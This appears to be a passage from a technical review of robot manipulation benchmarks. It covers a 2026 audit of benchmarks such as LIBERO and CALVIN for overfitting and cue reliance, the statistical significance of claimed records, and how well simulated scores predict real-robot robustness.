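A steady score can also mean that the policy can succeed with either of two cues. When Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked the direct route in π0.5 but left the objects in their usual places, the robot still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes. The direct route mattered a great deal once the object moved, because the two routes then pointed to different places. Testing only familiar scenes would not have shown this. Similarly, covering the blue mat may change nothing while the red cup is easy to see, even for a policy that would follow the mat to the wrong cup.

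### The June 2026 audit of manipulation benchmarks

In March 2026, 79 papers reported LIBERO results. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines LIBERO and four other widely used benchmarks for reasons a high score might not be evidence of general skill.

They first built a deliberately limited policy, or probe, with 0.09 billion parameters. It combines an image network with a small network that outputs actions, and has had no large-scale training on robot data. In the LIBERO and CALVIN tests, it receives an arbitrary code for each task and has no language encoder, which is possible because each benchmark uses a fixed list of instructions. The table compares the probe with the best published results from policies that also learned only by imitation. CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks a robot completes in a chain of five.

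| Benchmark | Probe | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unfamiliar scene | 3.24 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The probe's scores, including its 97.6% average on LIBERO, come from the checkpoint that did best on the test itself. At the end of training the average was 95.1%, which is still high, so a policy can do very well on LIBERO without understanding language. Jiang and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that other high-scoring policies lack understanding. Because the code identifies the task for the probe, the probe is a blind baseline only for language comprehension. Removing the instruction from a trained VLA instead shows how much that policy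 uses it.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the policies had overfit to the official test. In CALVIN's training data, the blocks start in many positions, but the official test always uses the same ones. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, the average number of tasks that X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. GR-1's average fell from 3.24 to 2.50, and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87. Drawing new sequences of tasks changed the averages by no more than 0.11.

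They regard the drops as evidence of overfitting to a narrow range of positions, and note that later policies lost more. But the proportional losses are quite similar, at 25%, 23% and 21%. The fixed positions may be easier than most of the others, in which case even a policy that nobody had tuned to the benchmark would lose about as much. Training and testing such a policy would help to separate the two explanations. One also can't tell from success counts alone whether the arms went to the blocks' usual places.

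The audit made similar changes to a block-stacking task in SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot set-ups. X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3% when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the policy may act as if every block is on the table, because height is hard to judge from one fixed camera. Recording the height at which the gripper closed would test this. Measuring drops in percentage points can make weak policies look robust. When the instruction reversed the order of the blocks, CogACT's success rate fell by only 11.1 points, from 20.8% to 9.7%, but that was 53% of its original success rate, compared with 48% for X-VLA on the raised blocks.

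SimplerEnv also leaves researchers free to choose their training data, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a policy had to generalise from real images to simulated ones. Most researchers use recordings from real robots, but Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task inside the simulator, with objects within 2.5 millimetres of their test positions along each horizontal axis. Their small policies, one per task with 22 million parameters each, succeeded in 91 of 96 trials (94.8%). The result previously reported for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and much broader training, was 92 of 96.

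Finally, they checked how many claimed records were statistically significant. Most papers publish only an average, which often isn't enough to tell. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 475 of 500 episodes and a new one in 485 of the same 500 (these numbers are invented). If the new policy succeeded everywhere the old one did and in ten more episodes, the test statistic is roughly 10/√10 ≈ 3.2, well above the threshold of 1.645. If their 25 and 15 failures never coincided, the policies differed in 40 episodes, and the statistic is about 10/√40 ≈ 1.58, just below it. A record is provably significant only if it passes under every arrangement that fits the published averages. These are the shares that did:

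- LIBERO: 19.8%
- SimplerEnv: 19.7%
- RoboCasa: 53.3%
- RoboTwin 2.0: 73.7%

The remaining records may still be true, and many would be easy to check if their authors published the result of every episode. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so the differences between successive records tend to be larger.

### Overfitting, weak generalisation and cue reliance

Jiang and colleagues object to using LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus as tests of overfitting. Both benchmarks include objects, views or instructions from outside the training range, so a policy might fail because it generalises poorly rather than because its designers tuned it to the benchmark. To avoid this ambiguity, Jiang and colleagues keep their own tests within the training range.

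One reply is that robots in use also face conditions outside their training range. Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue that buyers who fine-tune a robot on local data will want it to handle objects missing from that data, because further training costs money. For those buyers, poor generalisation is a serious fault whatever its cause. Both positions are reasonable, because LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus can show that a policy is unreliable in new conditions without showing that it is overfitted to LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite the two suites as evidence that a high score on a narrow test doesn't carry over to varied scenes.

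Neither conclusion amounts to cue reliance, and testing for cue reliance often requires going outside the training range. If the blue mat was under the red cup in every training episode, any trial that separates them is new. The experimenter can still use the same cups and mat, in positions that occurred in training, so that only the combination is new. If the mat was sometimes under the green cup in training, even the combination is familiar, and an unfamiliar image is a much less likely explanation for failure.

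### The minimum evidence for a claim of cue reliance

For the cup-and-mat robot, a convincing claim would need at least the following:

- The robot lifts the red cup reliably in normal trials. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, also recommend testing separately any other skill that a task requires. Here that means checking that the robot can lift the red cup from bare wood.
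- The experimenter changes only the mat's position and keeps the cups, lighting, camera and instruction the same.
- In the conflict trials, the mat and the instruction point to different cups, and no other familiar cue points to the same cup as the mat.
- A blind baseline shows how often a robot would choose each cup without the relevant information. Depending on the task, this could be a camera turned backwards, a fixed sequence of button presses, an invisible coin or a blank instruction.
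- Someone records which cup the gripper first closes on in every trial, including the failures, using rules fixed in advance.
- There are enough trials to distinguish the cue-following rate from the baseline, and the report includes the raw counts and a measure of uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

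The cue-following rate excludes trials in which the robot lifts neither cup, so the number of trials matters more than the success rates suggest. With 100 conflict trials per policy, the rates are 60/90 for policy A and 5/35 for policy B. The difference is 52 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 34 to 64 points by the method that Jiang and colleagues use for success rates. With 20 trials per policy and the same proportions, the counts would be 12/18 and 1/7, and the interval would be 9 to 73 points. Twenty trials, a common number on physical robots, would be just enough to show that the two policies differ, but too few to estimate the difference precisely.

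## Do benchmark scores predict robustness on real robots?

Simulated scores can often predict which of several policies will do best overall on a real robot. They predict a policy's success rate less reliably, and only a few small experiments have tested whether they predict which changes will reduce its performance most. Those experiments compare success rates or task progress, so they can validate a benchmark as a measure of how sensitive a policy is to changes, but not of which cues it relies on.

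### Success, rankings and weaknesses

Simulated trials can be used to estimate a policy's real success rate, its rank against other policies, and which changes to the scene harm it most. A simulator can get any one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose a policy lifts a red cup in 70% of simulated trials and 40% of real ones. The simulator has overestimated the success rate by 30 percentage points, but it may still rank the policy correctly against its competitors, which is what a buyer needs to know. It may also show correctly that moving the camera does more harm than recolouring the table, which would help an engineer decide what training data to collect.

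The following invented success rates are for four policies on a real robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| X | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Y | 58% | 35% | 10% |
| Z | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Researchers usually measure the sim-to-real correlation in one of three ways:

- The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.
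- The Spearman correlation, ρ, compares only the rankings. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks.
- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies, so lower is better.

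| Measure | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Each simulator swaps two neighbouring policies in the ranking, so the Spearman correlations are equal. Simulator 1 swaps X and Y, which differ by only 2 points on the real robot, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 4 = 0.01. Simulator 2 swaps Y and Z, which differ by 38 points, so its MMRV is 0.19. Simulator 1 also underestimates every policy by 10 to 30 points, but this does not worsen its score on any of the three measures.

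### Training the same kind of policy in simulation and on a robot

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) has 20 simulated tasks and varies 14 factors, including the colour and size of objects, the lighting, the table, the camera's position, friction and mass. The team rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. These tasks were fitting an object onto a square peg, sliding a block to a target, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces.

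PerAct, a policy that works from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, was trained once on five real demonstrations of each task and once in the simulator. Each version was then tested under the changes in the setting where it was trained, with ten attempts per test and three repetitions. Without any changes, the two versions' success rates differed by about 7 percentage points.

Pumacay and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates on the four tasks for each factor. R² averaged 0.614. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors, including lighting, extra objects and table colour, but only about 0.5 for the colour of the handled object, the table's texture and the camera's position.

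These values don't measure how well the simulator predicts the damage from a change. Suppose a new table colour has no effect in simulation, where the four tasks still score 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%. On the robot, the same change halves success to 45%, 30%, 15% and 5%. R² is then 1 because the hard tasks are hard in both settings, even though the simulator missed the damage.

The success rates are better evidence. Success in simulation and on the real robot differed by less than 5 points with new lighting, table colours, table textures, object textures or extra objects. Changing the colour of the handled object cut success on the real robot by 82.6%, and colour was also among the most harmful changes in simulation. But the real tests used only two alternatives for most factors, and the two colours tested may have been unusually difficult.

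Pumacay and colleagues tell participants in their simulated challenge to expect similar generalisation on real robots, but results from one kind of policy on four tasks are thin support for that. Because the simulated and real-robot versions had different training data, the experiment tests whether one training method produces similar weaknesses in both settings. It doesn't show whether a policy's simulated score predicts how the same policy will behave on a robot.

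In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a similar design. They trained ACT, a small policy that predicts short sequences of movements, on 60 real demonstrations of each of five tasks. It then made 20 attempts at each task under seven conditions: the normal scene, no instruction, and separate changes to the object's size, the object's colour, the background colour, the light colour and the table colour.

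Over the 35 combinations of task and condition, R² was 0.49. The best-fitting line was

simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1

with both in percent. A combination with 20% real success would therefore score about 32% in simulation, and one with 80% would score about 84%. Some of the scatter around the line comes from chance. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the real score is 11 points, so even a perfect simulator would not reach an R² of 1.

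Morgan and colleagues then divided each score by the success rate in the normal scene, to show how much the policy kept of its usual performance. On this scale, simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average. If the real robot keeps 70% of its usual success after a change, a typical simulated estimate would be about 58% or 82%. The simulation is accurate enough to distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, but not to rank two changes with similar effects.

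### When ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

In simulation, Morgan and colleagues also replaced the instruction with a paraphrase, random words or an instruction from another task. ACT's success hardly changed, even when they removed the instruction. They suggest that ACT ignores language, as OpenVLA-OFT appeared to do on LIBERO's Object suite.

One of these tests rewards a policy for ignoring language. It gives the robot an instruction from another task but still defines success as completing the original one, so a robot that tries to obey the instruction fails. The two-armed version of π0.5 lost 87.8% of its success in this test. It lost 91.2% when the instruction was random words, which no robot could obey, so obedience can't explain the whole loss. But the score doesn't distinguish a policy that tried to follow the new instruction from one that was confused by it.

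Removing the instruction was also one of the six changes in the real-world test. If ACT ignores language, this change will have the same effect in simulation as on the robot, namely none, however unrealistic the simulator is.

### Testing one policy in both settings

SIMPLER, a 2024 benchmark, tests this more directly by running policies trained on real recordings in simulated copies of real scenes, so the same policy can be scored both in simulation and on a real robot. It also introduced the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). SIMPLER's evidence applies to policies trained on real data. The 2026 audit of manipulation benchmarks found that a high score means much less for a policy trained on simulated demonstrations close to the test positions.

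In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) describe two obstacles to this kind of simulated test. If the simulated images look wrong, a policy trained on real images may fail for that reason alone. If the simulated arm responds differently to the same commands, its movements will drift from the real arm's. REALM addresses the first problem with realistic rendering. For the second, the researchers adjusted 14 friction and inertia settings for the simulated arm's joints until it closely followed three recorded movements of the real arm.

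They then built a simulated version of a scene in their laboratory and ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five changes to the scene's appearance or the movement required. All three VLAs had been trained on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from real robots of one standard design, but not on any data from the laboratory.

REALM measures progress as well as success. Putting an object into a container has five equally weighted stages: reaching it, grasping it, lifting it, moving it close to the container and getting it inside. A robot that lifts the object and then drops it scores 0.6. Partial credit helps when policies rarely finish a task, because success rates near zero can't show whether a change made performance worse.

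Real and simulated progress correlated strongly, both overall and under each of the five changes, and the two scores were generally close. Sedlacek and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every correlation, which is strong evidence that the correlations aren't zero but doesn't show that they are near 1. With 21 pairs of scores, for example, one for each combination of three policies and seven tasks, an r of about 0.67 would give p < 0.001.

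The real-robot tests covered only five of REALM's 15 changes. They left out the changes that affect only the instruction, which lowered performance surprisingly far in simulation, especially for π0. The tests therefore do not show whether π0 is equally weak at language on a real robot.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a policy uses the same visual information in both settings. They replayed one robot movement in reality and in simulation, and compared which parts of the images π0's action network weighted most heavily. The average similarity was 0.85, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the simulated images don't greatly change which parts the network weights. It doesn't show that the same feature determines the action in both settings, and without a score for unrelated images it is hard to tell whether 0.85 is high.

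### Three simulators and one real robot

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared REALM, SIMPLER and a third simulator, VLA-Arena, with the same real robot. The researchers tested five VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine tabletop tasks, or seven in SIMPLER. They made four types of change:

- vision, which altered blur, contrast and lighting;
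- layout, which moved the objects;
- language, which reworded the instruction;
- behaviour, which introduced unfamiliar objects to handle.

For each combination of policy, task and type of change, they ran 20 trials in simulation and five on the robot, for totals of 11,800 and 1,115. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the five policies and the real ranking:

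| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

No simulator was best at everything. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real-robot ranking exactly under instruction changes but was unrelated to it under visual changes.

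Five policies are too few to establish much, however. If a simulator ranked them at random, its correlation with the real ranking would be at least 0.9 in 5 of the 120 possible orderings (about 4%), at least 0.7 in 14 (12%) and at least 0.6 in 21 (17.5%). SIMPLER's 0.7 and REALM's 0.6 under visual changes are therefore weak evidence that either is better than chance. The difference between them is also the smallest possible, because with five policies and no ties the correlation can change only in steps of 0.1.

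The ranking on real robots is uncertain too. Each policy's success rate under one type of change comes from about 45 real trials. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and about 10 for the difference between two policies. Policies whose true success rates differ by only a few points could easily swap places in a repeat of the experiment.

The MMRV accounts for such near-ties. Under visual changes, it was 0.188 for VLA-Arena, 0.102 for SIMPLER and 0.046 for REALM. REALM's ranking had a slightly lower Spearman correlation than SIMPLER's, but the policies it misordered performed more similarly on the robot.

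The researchers also checked whether mismatched objects could explain the differences between simulators. In REALM, they replaced the banana in one task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. Success rates changed, but the policies stayed in the same order. They conclude that a simulator's overall realism matters more than the exact object, though they tested this on only one task in one simulator. They also caution that their results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

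### A good ranking under change may only reflect general skill

A policy that is generally better will usually also perform better when the lighting changes. π0.5 ranked first or second in 14 of the 15 rankings in the June comparison, so a simulator's rankings could be largely correct even if they reflected only π0.5's general strength.

Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of normal trials and 60% under new lighting, while another succeeds in 50% and 48%. The first policy ranks higher under new lighting, but the second is far less sensitive to it, dropping 2 percentage points instead of 30. A simulator could rank the two correctly under new lighting and still be wrong about which drops more. Correlating each policy's drop in success rate in simulation with its drop on the robot would directly test whether the simulator predicts sensitivity, but the published rankings compare success rates.

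### Which changes hurt most?

The June comparison did ask whether each simulator identifies the most damaging type of change. For each policy, the researchers calculated

I = (highest success − success under this change) / (highest success − lowest success)

The highest and lowest values are taken over the types of change. If a policy succeeds in 70% of trials with visual changes, 60% with new wording, 50% with new layouts and 30% with unfamiliar objects, the values of I are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

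| Setting | Vision | Language | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

REALM ranked all four types of change by harm in the same order as the real-robot tests, although it exaggerated the relative harm from new wording. In VLA-Arena, new layouts were the most damaging change. An engineer who relied on VLA-Arena might have collected demonstrations with objects in new positions, even though the real robot had more trouble with unfamiliar objects.

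The formula removes the size of the losses. A policy with success rates of 70%, 69%, 68% and 66% has the same values of I as the example policy, although its largest difference is 4 points instead of 40. The formula also leaves out success in the normal scene. REALM's close match therefore shows that it reproduces the relative order and spacing of the losses, but not that it predicts how much a change will lower the success rate.

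On the real robot, unfamiliar objects and new layouts did the most harm, and both can require a different movement. The match between benchmark and real-robot results therefore largely reflects competence rather than reliance on irrelevant features. Visual changes, which test that reliance more directly, did the least harm, but they included only blur, contrast and lighting. In the Factor World experiments, a new table surface lowered the real robot's performance by 39 points.

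The researchers had to alter REALM's layout test before using it. They say the original kept the target object in place and changed only the objects around it, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement. Their version moved the target, which better tests whether the policy can find the object, but REALM's 0.9 for layout therefore comes from the altered test.

They argue more generally that simulators that rank policies correctly also reproduce the policies' pattern of weaknesses. They compared only three simulators, but two unrelated rankings of three items match exactly one time in six.

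### Light fine-tuning in the simulator

A policy trained only on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the rendering is unfamiliar. To reduce this problem, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a few simulated demonstrations of each task in REALM and tested them again:

| Agreement with the real robot | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of policies, average Spearman | 0.700 | 0.875 |
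| Ranking of policies, average MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Pattern of weaknesses, Pearson | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Pattern of weaknesses, mean error in I | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Fine-tuning made the simulated results more like the real ones, but it didn't always make the policies more successful. For example, the π models got worse at stacking a cube.

Of the amounts of fine-tuning data the researchers tried, ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement between the simulator and the real robot. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it reproduced their weaknesses less accurately than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had overfitted to individual tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. If so, the extra training may have made them rely more on the scene and less on the instruction, which would make them look more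 robust in simulation than they were on the robot.

The researchers could identify ten as the best number only because they had the real-robot results. Someone using the simulator to avoid real tests would not know when to stop, and the best number may differ for other tasks and policies.

### High correlations for overall performance

Several 2026 benchmarks report higher correlations, but these are for overall performance. Two of them rely on RoboArena, a network of real robots on which evaluators compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. Its tests cover many places and tasks, but Sedlacek and colleagues point out that it doesn't vary one factor at a time, so agreement with RoboArena can't show whether a simulator accurately reproduces the effect of lighting or backgrounds.

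Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes for *MolmoSpaces*. They compared simulated success at picking up objects with results from 752 RoboArena tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Correlations for opening and closing things like drawers were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

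They also tested sensitivity, but only in simulation. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist reduced π0.5's success rate to 2%, while covering the external camera reduced it to 20%. Changing the brightness had little effect. When the instruction used verbs that were common in the DROID data, π0 came within 1% of π0.5, but with other wording it was 14% behind. We can't infer from the high correlation with RoboArena whether policies are equally sensitive to the choice of verb on real robots.

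*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained on DROID on 120 new simulated tasks. Four of the policies also had RoboArena ratings, and RoboLab ranked them in the same order as RoboArena (Spearman correlation of 1.00). Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least that high 16% of the time. Yang and colleagues consider the ranking more informative because RoboArena reports ratings based on wins and losses, while RoboLab reports success rates. They leave correlations for individual tasks to future work.

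RoboLab's sensitivity tests used two simple tasks, again only in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials with new backgrounds and 85% with the external camera moved, but only 60% with the wrist camera moved. MolmoSpaces also found that π0.5 depended more on the wrist camera, so the result probably isn't specific to one simulator, though both simulators could differ from reality in the same way.

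X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a linear correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. This figure comes from one model, so it can't show that the simulator ranks different models correctly. The report also tested four fine-tuned policies in simulation under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The best policy's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3%, but the correlation doesn't establish that it would fall by the same amount on a real robot.

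Real-world checks can be much smaller than the benchmarks they support. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes and collected 8,749 human judgements of which of two policies had done better. They compared simulation with a real robot for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded in both settings, and Octo failed in both. The researchers explain that a fuller comparison would require physically recreating many recorded scenes, with the same objects, textures and camera positions, which is the work their benchmark is meant to replace.

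Jangir and colleagues automatically reconstructed 70 scenes from the same collection of real videos that SIMPLER's four scenes came from. All the policies they compared on both benchmarks scored higher in SIMPLER's scenes. They suggest that SIMPLER's small selection overestimates performance. That is plausible, but reconstruction errors could also make their scenes harder than the real ones. Real trials in a random sample of the 70 scenes would help distinguish the two explanations.

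### Distracting suites, games and planted cues

All of these comparisons with real robots use simulated arms that handle objects. None includes the Distracting Control Suite, KAGE-Bench or the modified Procgen games, and none adds a misleading cue to the training data. Their correlations are therefore not evidence that scores on those benchmarks predict robustness on real robots. The KAGE-Bench paper doesn't present the benchmark as a substitute for real-world conditions.

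Benchmark scores might predict which training methods produce more robust policies for real robots, even when the benchmarked policies can't run on those robots. A policy that makes a simulated cheetah run can't pick up a cup with a robot arm. But if one training method produces policies that are more robust to video backgrounds in simulation, it may also produce robot policies that are more robust to a cluttered kitchen. The two Colosseum experiments have a suitable design for testing this, because they trained separate policies in simulation and on real data. However, each used only one type of policy on the robot, so neither could show whether the better method in simulation is also better in reality.

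Planted cues raise a further difficulty because a policy learns its shortcuts from its own training data. A policy trained on simulated demonstrations in LIBERO learns the spurious correlations in LIBERO, and a robot trained on other recordings will learn different ones. A policy trained on real data keeps its shortcuts in a simulator, but they affect its behavior only if the simulator reproduces the cue. For example, a policy that has learned to associate a particular laboratory's wall with a particular task may appear free of that shortcut in every simulated room without such a wall.

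Gerigk et al. and Xing et al. found policies that followed misleading cues both in simulation and on physical robots, so the problem isn't limited to simulators. However, the simulated and physical experiments used different tasks and training data, so we can't tell from them whether a policy that follows a cue in 60% of simulated trials would follow it about as often on a physical robot.

Matching success rates would not settle that question either, because the simulated robot might fail by following the mat and the real one by dropping the cup, as with policies A and B in the earlier example.
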